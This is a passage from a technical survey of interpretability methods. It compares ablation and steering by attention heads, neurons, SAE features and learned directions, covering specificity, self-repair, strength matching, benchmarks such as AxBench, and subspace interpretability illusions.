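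The component circuits also can't show how specific ablating heads alone would be, because they include MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks made up at most 41 percent of a circuit, but the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. Ablating any of these circuits therefore zeroed at least half of the model's 28 MLP blocks, and it would be surprising if other tasks had survived. In the two Gemma models, averaged gradients produced circuits that were 93.5 and 98.5 percent MLP blocks. The three shared heads in Llama do appear to have general roles. One mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task.

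Merullo and colleagues (2024), cited by Li and Subramani, found that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences shared 78 percent of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Ablating the shared heads would presumably harm performance on both tasks. But both tasks require the model to pick the right item from a list in the prompt, so the overlap may reflect a common algorithm, and it doesn't show that the same heads also matter for a task such as addition.

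Ablating coarse units can be specific. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits, keeping only components that appeared on every prompt, and ablated the components found in just one circuit of each pair. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

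### What smaller units give up

The neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent across prompts. Most neurons that mattered on one prompt didn't matter on most other prompts for the same task, so the median circuit covered only 3.9 percent of a prompt's important neurons. SAE features did only slightly better. If the goal is to disable a skill on every prompt, a specific set of neurons may therefore miss much of what the model uses.

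Editing smaller units can also miss the mechanism. Ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences didn't change accuracy on that task, probably because the task depends mainly on attention heads and these circuits could contain only MLP neurons.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower task, subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb when they left about 200 MLP neurons intact and set the others to their averages. Ablating only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits of SAE features were about the same size. Circuits built from the activations inside an MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from its output, which fits the introduction's point that only the axes inside an MLP have a special status.

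### Whole nodes or single edges

MIB's circuit track tests how small a part of the model can reproduce its behaviour on a task. It uses the two area scores defined earlier. A low CMD means the circuits behave like the full model, and a high CPR means they perform the task well.

Some methods score separate edges, while others score the components themselves, called nodes. The table gives the CMD for both types, using averaged gradients.

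| Task | Model | Edges | Nodes | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Mary-and-John sentences | Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Addition and subtraction | Llama-3.1 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Science questions (easy) | Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

With a single gradient instead of an average, nodes scored 0.38 on GPT-2 small and edges still scored 0.03.

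If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to one tested size and everything from the next size on, its CMD would depend only on where that jump occurred. A jump between 50 and 100 percent of the edges gives a CMD of 0.75, the same as for random circuits. A jump between 2 and 5 percent gives 0.035, close to the edge method's score on GPT-2 small. The node method's 0.27 lies between the scores for a jump ending at 20 percent (0.15) and one ending at 50 percent (0.35). Real curves rise more gradually, but node circuits seem to need roughly four to ten times as many edges as edge circuits.

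The counting rule could produce a gap of that size by itself. A head in GPT-2 small's first layer has 409 outgoing edges, and including the head counts all of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports an average of seven supported connections from a head to other heads. If the first-layer head used only seven, an edge method could include the same connections with a fifty-eighth as many edges. Mueller and colleagues also say node circuits likely do poorly because each node has many edges.

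One of their tests doesn't depend on circuit size. They trained a small transformer to implement a known circuit, then checked how well each method ranked the true edges above the others, where 1 is a perfect score. The two edge methods that average gradients scored 0.71 and 0.81, the corresponding node method scored 0.62, and random scoring got 0.44. Node scores were therefore less informative even without the penalty for extra edges. This is partly unavoidable, since a node's score can't distinguish one of its edges from another.

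MIB's node methods may also be weaker than necessary, because they select individual coordinates of each component's output. In the work on subject-verb agreement, circuits built from MLP output coordinates had to be 100 times larger.

Nodes had a better CPR than edges in at least one case, multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 (1.87 compared with 1.05), although their CMD was worse (0.33 compared with 0.14). The node circuits favoured the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises both CPR and CMD.

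Edge methods improved further in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. On the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small, one team reached a CPR of 2.43 by averaging the scores of four edge methods, compared with 2.30 for exact patching of each edge and 1.85 for MIB's best gradient method. Another team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Together with two other changes to edge selection, this raised the CPR on the same task in Llama-3.1 from 2.08 to 2.39. CMD had little room to improve because the baselines on GPT-2 small already scored 0.02 to 0.03. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where the best edge methods scored 0.01. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly wins, because the ranking depends on the metric.

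These scores show that edges describe a task more compactly than nodes do. They don't measure specificity, because none of them measures damage to other tasks.

### Zero or average?

The value used to replace a head's output can change which heads seem to matter. In Li and Janson's experiments, component rankings from mean and resample ablation had a correlation of about 0.83 with those from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

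A small informal experiment from 2026 shows that switching from zero ablation to mean ablation can overturn a conclusion. It used an SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and a feature that is active when a token repeats. Such features are related to induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A". Setting the output of one of the layer's heads to zero lowered the feature's activation by 57 percent, which suggested that the head drives the feature. Replacing the same head's output with its average raised the activation by 7 percent. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14 percent, so the results no longer pointed to any one head as the source.

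The same experiment compared heads with SAE features by how much accuracy the model lost on induction prompts:

| Ablated | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Top 5 SAE features | 2.6 |
| Most influential single head | 6.6 |
| Top 50 SAE features | 10.1 |
| 50 random SAE features | less than 1 |

Ablating the best head had more effect than ablating five SAE features and less than ablating fifty. A head in this model computes 256 numbers, so ablating the fifty features had a larger effect while changing fewer dimensions. But it also removed information that earlier layers had added to the residual stream, which ablating a head in layer 12 leaves in place. The results cover one layer and artificial prompts, and the effect of ablating the top fifty features rose to 12.2 and 18.8 points when the SAE was retrained with other random seeds. The experiment also didn't measure what else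 the ablations damaged.

The main concern for specificity is spoofing, where the inserted value itself disrupts later layers. This disruption could affect any task and make heads look less specific than they are. But it doesn't seem to explain the low specificity of component circuits, since Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also make a head look less important than it is, because later parts of the model make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so might have explained the redundancy.

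Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text. They start from a head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. If nothing compensated, ablating the head would lower the logit by just that amount. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

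Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, and replacing its output with one from an unrelated text reduces this effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the fall in the logit understates the head's direct effect by 60 percent.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. So a fixed correction factor can't recover a head's true importance from its ablation score.

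Some of the repair comes from a rescaling step. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head whose output affects only this last step, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

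With an original logit of 15 (an invented figure), a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, this gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30 percent of self-repair. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add, but cancel less when the head's output is missing.

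The type of ablation also affects how often the divisor shrinks. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the divisor shrank on 91 percent with resampling, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zeroing.

Self-repair can also occur after SAE features are removed. Cho and colleagues saw words recover after they removed the matching features in one collection of SAEs but not in two others. A head with strong backup could therefore score lower than a less important SAE feature with no backup. Recording the direct effect as well as the final logit would reveal some of these cases, though the direct effect excludes anything a head contributes through later components.

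### Choosing heads as a set

The heads that score highest when tested one at a time may not form the best set, one reason being that heads can back each other up. If two heads can replace each other, ablating either one does little, while ablating both may do a lot. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that changing two heads together in GPT-2 small sometimes had more effect than the sum of the separate changes and sometimes less.

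They compared ways of choosing heads that affect gender bias. The edit replaces a head's attention weights, which determine how much it draws from each token, with its weights on an altered prompt, such as one with "he" in place of "she". The score is the relative change in the odds of an anti-stereotypical continuation over a stereotypical one, so 0 means no change and 1 means the odds doubled. The table gives results on WinoBias, a set of sentences about occupations. "Greedy" adds the most helpful head at each step, and the learned mask adjusts all the choices together by gradient descent.

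| Model | Share of heads | Best of 1,000 random sets | Top heads tested singly | Greedy | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 10% | 0.190 | 0.374 | 0.391 | 0.381 |
| GPT-2 medium | 40% | 0.336 | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.404 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 0.322 | 0.279 | – | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 0.351 | 0.415 | – | 2.747 |

In GPT-2 medium, testing each head alone worked almost as well as choosing heads together. In Llama-3.2-1B, the learned mask had a much larger effect, and at 10 percent the individually tested heads did worse than the best random set. But on WinoGender, a similar dataset, the individually tested heads beat the mask at 10 percent in the same model, by 0.450 to 0.366. The greedy search was slightly better than the mask in GPT-2 medium but took about 1,000 minutes on WinoBias, compared with 5 for the mask.

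When Yan and colleagues put heads and MLP neurons in one pool, the method selected almost only neurons. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 of these neurons and only 384 heads, and changing many neurons together had a stronger effect. When they instead grouped each layer's neurons into a single block, the method selected a mix of heads and blocks, such as eight heads and two MLP blocks for a budget of ten components in LLaMA-13B. Whether the method selects heads can therefore depend on how a researcher divides the model into units.

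DAS fits all the directions in its subspace together, so comparing it with heads ranked one at a time puts the heads at a disadvantage. A jointly learned set of heads would give a fairer comparison of effect. The specificity of that set would still need a separate test, because Yan and colleagues optimised and measured only the change in bias, and a set of heads that nearly quadruples the odds may also change much else.

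## Do the rankings hold when interventions are equally strong?

Some rankings hold. In AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, the best learned direction outperforms SAE features at every level of side effects. The ranking of SAE features is less stable because it depends heavily on how researchers select and label them.

Strength matters most in steering, where the experimenter sets it.

### Why equal dimensions do not mean equal strength

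The number of dimensions an intervention edits doesn't measure its strength. Steering along one direction is a one-dimensional edit whether it adds 5 units or 500. But if the activation has length 100, adding 5 units changes it only slightly, while adding 500 makes that direction outweigh everything else in the vector.

A one-dimensional edit can also move an activation farther than an edit with many dimensions. If the activations for Paris and Tokyo in Llama2-7B differ by a vector of length 80, a random subspace of 164 dimensions contains about 4 percent of the squared difference, so swapping it moves the activation by about 16 units. Steering along a single direction with a strength of 50 moves it three times as far.

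A fair comparison can match four things:

- **Effect on the target.** The experimenter adjusts each method's strength until the intended behaviour moves equally far, then compares the side effects.
- **Size of the activation change.** The experimenter holds ‖h\* − h‖/‖h‖ equal, where h is the original activation and h\* the edited one, then compares the effects.
- **Layers and positions touched.** Both methods edit the same layers and the same tokens.
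- **Subspace available.** An edit to ten SAE features can move the activation only along those ten directions, while a steering vector can point anywhere. Projecting the steering vector onto the span of the ten directions removes this advantage.

Matching interventions by effect shows which method is more specific, while matching them by size shows which is more efficient. A small edit in a sensitive direction can disturb more answers than a large edit in a direction that later layers hardly use.

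### The same change at one layer or forty

Suppose a model has 40 layers and every residual stream vector has length 100. One edit adds a vector of length 20 at the output of layer 20, and another adds a vector of length 0.5 at each of the 40 layers. The added lengths sum to 20 in both cases, but the first edit's vector is 20 percent as long as the residual stream vector it is added to, while each of the second edit's vectors is 0.5 percent as long.

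Suppose the behaviour depends on an attention head in layer 21 that responds only to a shift of at least 12 units along a certain direction. The first edit shifts the head's input by 20 units along that direction. If the second edit uses the same direction at every layer, and the layers pass the additions on unchanged, the shift reaches 10 units by layer 21. If each layer instead has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the head receives only the half unit from layer 20. Both shifts are below 12 units, so the spread-out edit fails where the one-layer edit works, although their totals are equal.

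The result also depends on how one computes the total. Some measures take the square root of the sum of squared lengths. On such a measure, the spread-out edit can add 3.2 units per layer and match the one-layer edit. If the edits at all layers share a direction, about 63 units then reach layer 21, three times as many as from the one-layer edit.

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that in one model, SAE interventions had an advantage when they matched only the total change, but did worse when they also matched the layer and the subspace.

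Two single-layer edits may not be comparable if they are made at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that SAE features need stronger steering at deeper layers. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7 percent of the features tested at layer 20 didn't respond at any strength tried, compared with 46 percent at layer 36. Averaging only over the features that respond would therefore make layer 36 look easier to steer than it is.

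### Why equal length does not mean equal disturbance

Two vectors of the same length at the same layer can disturb the output by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match directions on the KL divergence they cause on unrelated prompts. For a small edit that adds c times a direction v, this divergence κ and the change Δs in a behaviour score s are approximately

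κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv and Δs ≈ c vᵀ∇s

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small step in each direction, and ∇s is the gradient of the score.

For example, let two directions of length 1 have the same slope, vᵀ∇s = 0.1, but let vᵀFv be 0.02 for the first and 0.0002 for the second. At a strength of 5, both raise the score by 0.5, but the first causes a divergence of 0.25 and the second only 0.0025. Bringing both divergences to 0.1 requires lowering the first direction's strength to 3.2 and raising the second's to 32. The second direction then raises the score ten times as much as the first. Since the formulas hold only for small edits, Luo and colleagues find the strength by running the model and measuring the divergence.

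This divergence measures one kind of side effect, so when two interventions are matched on it, a larger effect is evidence of greater specificity, at least on unrelated prompts.

### Success against coherence

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared methods by plotting intervention success against the relative size of the edit, and output coherence against success. They didn't compare methods by the strength setting α because it means different things for different methods. For an SAE, they set the chosen feature to α times the largest feature activation, while for a probe they added α times its weight vector to the activation.

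The comparison includes two lenses. The logit lens multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer, to score every token in the vocabulary. To steer towards coffee, the experimenter raises the score of "coffee" and uses an approximate inverse of the matrix to convert the scores back into an activation. The tuned lens adds a learned linear transformation. The other methods are SAEs, linear probes, steering vectors made from average differences in activations, and ReFT-r1, a learned direction available for only one of the models.

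Bhalla and colleagues tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B, on 210 open-ended prompts such as the start of a sentence about a favourite museum. An edit succeeded if the next 30 tokens mentioned the chosen topic, one of ten words or phrases such as "chess" or "San Francisco". A language model rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

At equal edit sizes, the lenses generally succeeded most often, though ReFT-r1 did better in Gemma-2-2B. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. When the output had to stay within one point of the unedited model's average coherence, the logit lens succeeded about 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 percent. The remaining methods generally offered worse trade-offs between success and coherence. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

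The test suits lenses unusually well because each of their coordinates is a token, and success meant that a particular word or phrase appeared. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens at all for the concept of writing in French, and no editing method did consistently well on this and two other complex concepts.

The measure of edit size also penalizes SAEs, because Bhalla and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's output without restoring the reconstruction error. Even an edit that changes no feature therefore has a size above zero. Inaccurate labels also explain some of the SAEs' weakness. For example, a feature labelled as referring to coffee sometimes turned out to encode beans. The probes all classified their test sentences perfectly but still steered poorly, often because they had learned accidental differences between the two sets of sentences.

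SAE edits were nearly perpendicular to lens edits even when both succeeded. Two methods can therefore succeed equally well using different directions, and restricting one method to the other's subspace could remove most of its effect.

### SAE features against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on a much larger set of concepts. There were 500 concepts for each of four sites (two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B), all taken from published labels of SAE features, so each concept came with a feature that was supposed to encode it. Supervised methods got 144 examples per concept, and each steering method could use only one direction.

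The benchmark matches dimensions and layers but lets strength vary. For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the one that worked best on five instructions, and scored it on five others. A language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. An edit that does nothing gets almost no credit, unlike on RAVEL.

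The table shows averages over the four sites. Detection is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often a method beats the SAE feature on the same concept, with ties counting as half. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
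| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The probe is among the best detectors but steers worse than an SAE feature. Choosing the SAE feature that best detects the concept raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score. These results fit the earlier finding that editing a direction that predicts a concept may have little effect.

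ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the desired responses more likely when added. Like DAS, it learns from how an edit changes the output. Such training doesn't ensure a high score, though. Wu and colleagues trained a plain steering vector on the same responses, and it scored only 0.026. Strength may be part of the reason, because training fixed that vector's length, while the other methods used directions of length 1.

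Tuning gives each method its best overall score, but methods can reach those scores with different side effects. Wu and colleagues also plotted the concept score against the instruction score as strength grew. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions. At any instruction score, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score of the steering methods, so its lead isn't due to a favorable choice of strength.

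### How much better selection helps

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes the weak SAE scores to the choice of features. Some features mostly detect patterns in the input, others mostly promote certain words in the output, and few do both. Published labels usually describe only what a feature detects.

Their remedy is an output score. They apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and list the 20 tokens it should promote. Then they amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. With p for its probability, r for its rank and V for the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

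(1 − r/V) p

over its value without the edit. Computing it takes about one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

The next table shows steering scores on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B. The filter keeps only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
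| SAE, with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtered SAE features score close to ReFT-r1 at layer 20 and higher than it at layer 31. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over AxBench's figure was already present when the SAE features were rerun without filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that this could be because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. The other methods' scores come from the original run, so part of the narrower gap may not be due to the features.

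The filter also removes concepts whose feature fails it from the SAE average, while the baseline averages cover all 500 concepts per layer. A fairer test would score ReFT-r1 on only the concepts that remain. The filtered score does show that SAE features can steer well where a suitable one exists, and a user can apply the filter in advance to identify which features to avoid.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replace the labels instead. They match features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature fits the tag "baseball" if it is active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. After discarding features with very low output scores, they keep the 50 best matches per site and tune the steering strength separately for each match. On several sites, SAE steering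 came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting.

Here too the concepts changed along with the method. Common tags are simpler than many of AxBench's labels, and prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept score mostly closed, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. But their procedure starts from features and finds concepts that fit them, so users can't use it to find out whether a concept they already have in mind has a good feature.

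A later paper, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is still not best. Features whose directions resemble a probe's direction often steer about as well, so adding the pieces of a split feature may help. Each added feature also makes the edit larger, so a fair test would have to hold the edit's total size fixed.

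### How far steering can go before it does damage

One can also fix the acceptable damage, rather than the size, and let each method use the best strength that stays within it. Raj (November 2026) developed this approach in *How Far Can You Steer?* for contrastive activation addition (CAA), a difference-in-means method whose examples are pairs of opposite answers to the same question. Raj tested it by steering seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, both up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

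The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the layer by how far steering moves the behaviour on validation questions.
2. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest gain among those that stay within the damage budget on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. The budget is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy, and the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval has to stay within it on all three.
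3. Freeze both choices and test them on new questions.

The gain is how far steering shifts the probability of the behaviour's answer, relative to its one alternative, in the intended direction. Over 109 distinct settings, it averaged 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones, with a confidence interval of 0.105 to 0.144. The effect on behaviour held up on new questions, but the limits on damage were harder to keep. With a budget of 1 point, only 9 of 24 settings both moved the behaviour and stayed within the budget on new questions, and in 32 other cases the procedure had chosen not to steer. With 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. Some failures at 1 point may be due to noise, since a wide confidence interval can exceed the budget even if steering does no harm.

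Raj tested 20 control directions of each of three types at every setting to check whether any disturbance of the same strength would work as well as the CAA vector. The first type had the same length as the CAA vector. The second came from the same pairs of answers with randomly swapped labels, rescaled to that length. The third consisted of random directions scaled to cause the same KL divergence as the CAA vector on prompts about the other six behaviours.

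| Control | Average gain of controls | Settings where CAA exceeds the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Same off-target divergence | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

CAA's gain of 0.124 is therefore far above what size or general disturbance produces on average. The controls average near zero, but individual controls can still change the behaviour, because increases and decreases cancel out in the average. In Luo and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-14B, CAA moved the behaviour score by 4.23 at a fixed divergence, and the top 5 percent of random directions moved it by more than 2.35.

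Shuffling labels can also produce controls that resemble the direction being tested. If the two answers in every pair differed by exactly the same vector, reversing some pairs at random would give an average that points along this vector or directly against it (unless the pairs cancel exactly), and rescaling would restore its full length. Half of the controls would then be the tested direction itself. Real pairs vary more, but Luo and colleagues found that 25 percent of their shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Using more pairs doesn't solve this, because the average's component along the original direction shrinks at the same rate as its total length. This overlap makes shuffled controls a stricter comparison than they appear to be, and it may be why CAA exceeds them least often in Raj's table.

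The damage budget limits losses only on the three benchmarks used to measure damage. On grade-school mathematics, which was not one of them, the settings chosen with the 3-point budget lowered accuracy by 10.2 points on average, although the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

Raj's results also show why interventions of the same size should be compared at the same layer. At seven depths, Raj steered with vectors 20 percent as long as a typical residual stream vector and measured how much steering one behaviour moved the others. The average shift was 0.036 at 42 percent of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

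Raj tested only one steering method, so the study doesn't rank CAA against SAE features or learned directions. The same procedure could rank them if every method had the same damage budget and the same amount of tuning for layer and strength.

### Adjusting for size afterwards

When edits differ in size, a regression can partly correct for the difference. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues used this approach in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), an audit of SAE features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used two Gemma 3 models and eight datasets, and edited one feature at a time by setting it to zero or its average, or by raising it. As controls, they edited randomly chosen features that were active on the test questions.

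The measure is the absolute change in the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. For edits to the words of the question or the answer options, selected features changed the margin by 0.187 on average and random ones by 0.146. The regression compares features at equal edit size, measured by how far the feature's activation moved relative to its usual variation. It also controls for the number of tokens edited, how often the feature is active, the original margin and several other factors.

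| Words edited | Difference before adjustment | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options together | 0.041 | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.048) |
| Question only | 0.023 | 0.008 (−0.001 to 0.017) |
| Options only | 0.058 | 0.049 (0.014 to 0.084) |

Only the advantage on the answer options clearly survives. Edit size probably doesn't fully explain the smaller differences. The median edit was smaller for selected features than for random ones (11.5 compared with 14.2 standard deviations), so correcting for size alone should have widened the gap. The other factors, or the equal weight that the regression gives each feature, must account for some of the change. The measure of size also leaves out the length of each feature's direction, so two edits that count as equal can still move the activation by different amounts.

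A larger shift in the margin didn't mean more corrected answers either. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested features chosen by a method based on HalluSAE, a detector of false statements, editing only the last token of the prompt. These features moved the margin by 1.76, compared with 0.15 for the same number of tests on the features from their own selection, but the two sets did not clearly differ in how often they corrected wrong answers. The typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58 percent of prompts and the typical feature from their own selection on about 0.1 percent, so interventions with the same number of features differed greatly in strength.

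## Can a small, effective subspace be the wrong explanation?

Swapping a single direction can produce the predicted answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. A subspace can also control an answer without encoding the concept researchers think it encodes. Neither problem shows up in the effect score or the number of dimensions.

### How two useless directions combine into an effective one

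For a swap to work, activations must differ along the chosen direction between the two prompts, and later layers must respond to that difference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts:

- A disconnected part varies with the concept, but later layers ignore it.
- A dormant part has the same value on all ordinary prompts, but would change the output if it took another value.

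Suppose a component has two neurons. The first is −1 for European cities and 1 for Asian ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, though a positive value would push the model towards "Asia". The model gets the continent from outside this component. Paris has the activation (−1, 0) and Tokyo has (1, 0). The table shows what happens to Paris when an experimenter swaps in values from Tokyo.

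| Swapped | Edited activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (1, 0) | None |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | None |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Towards "Asia" |

In the last row, the difference between the cities is (2, 0), and its component along the direction is (1, 1). Adding that to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The swap has used variation in the first neuron, which nothing reads, to give the second neuron a value that never occurs naturally. For a direction at an angle a to the first axis, the second neuron moves by 2 sin a cos a, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search such as DAS, which optimises only for changing the answer, would therefore favour an equal mix of the two parts.

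### The same pattern in GPT-2

MLPs have many disconnected directions because their hidden layers are wider than their outputs. In GPT-2 small, an output matrix turns 3,072 hidden activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. A subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions therefore has no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) on the sentences about Mary and John. The four heads that signal the position of the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, and earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little. They used DAS to learn one direction for the position signal in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They then split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't. In the residual stream, every direction affects some later head,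 so they based the split there on the three heads that do most to copy the correct name.

The table gives the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that each swap removes. At 100 percent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100 percent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
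| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| – only the part that is ignored | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – only the part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| – only the part that is ignored | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helps the correct name, while swapping one direction within it removes almost half of that name's advantage. Removing the part of that direction that the model ignores eliminates most of this effect, even though swapping the ignored part alone does nothing. The direction in the residual stream works almost as well without its ignored part.

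Both directions have one dimension, so a dimension budget can't distinguish them. Testing on new examples doesn't help either, because these results already come from names, objects, places and sentence templates that DAS hadn't trained on. The MLP effect also grew to 62 percent of the logit difference when DAS could use 100 dimensions.

Another experiment suggests that the direction depends little on what this MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights, swapped activations along the direction it found, and added the resulting change in output to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than swapping along the original direction did. They expect such directions in most MLPs between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The residual stream carries the signal into the MLP's hidden activations,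 where it also varies along ignored directions, and some other hidden direction can always write the signal back to the stream.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL. Swapping the activation along one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but this failed when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. In layers 20 to 35, a similar edit closely matched ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. A successful ROME edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

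### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that testing explanations by dropping the ignored part would also reject good ones.

Wu and colleagues use a network from the original paper that copies its input x. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The third neuron seems to carry the input. Swapping it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Swapping the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, but the change comes through the dormant second neuron. Wu and colleagues then apply the test to the third neuron. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with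 that vector gives an output of 1.8. The output changes by 0.8 instead of 4, so the apparently correct direction keeps 20 percent of its effect.

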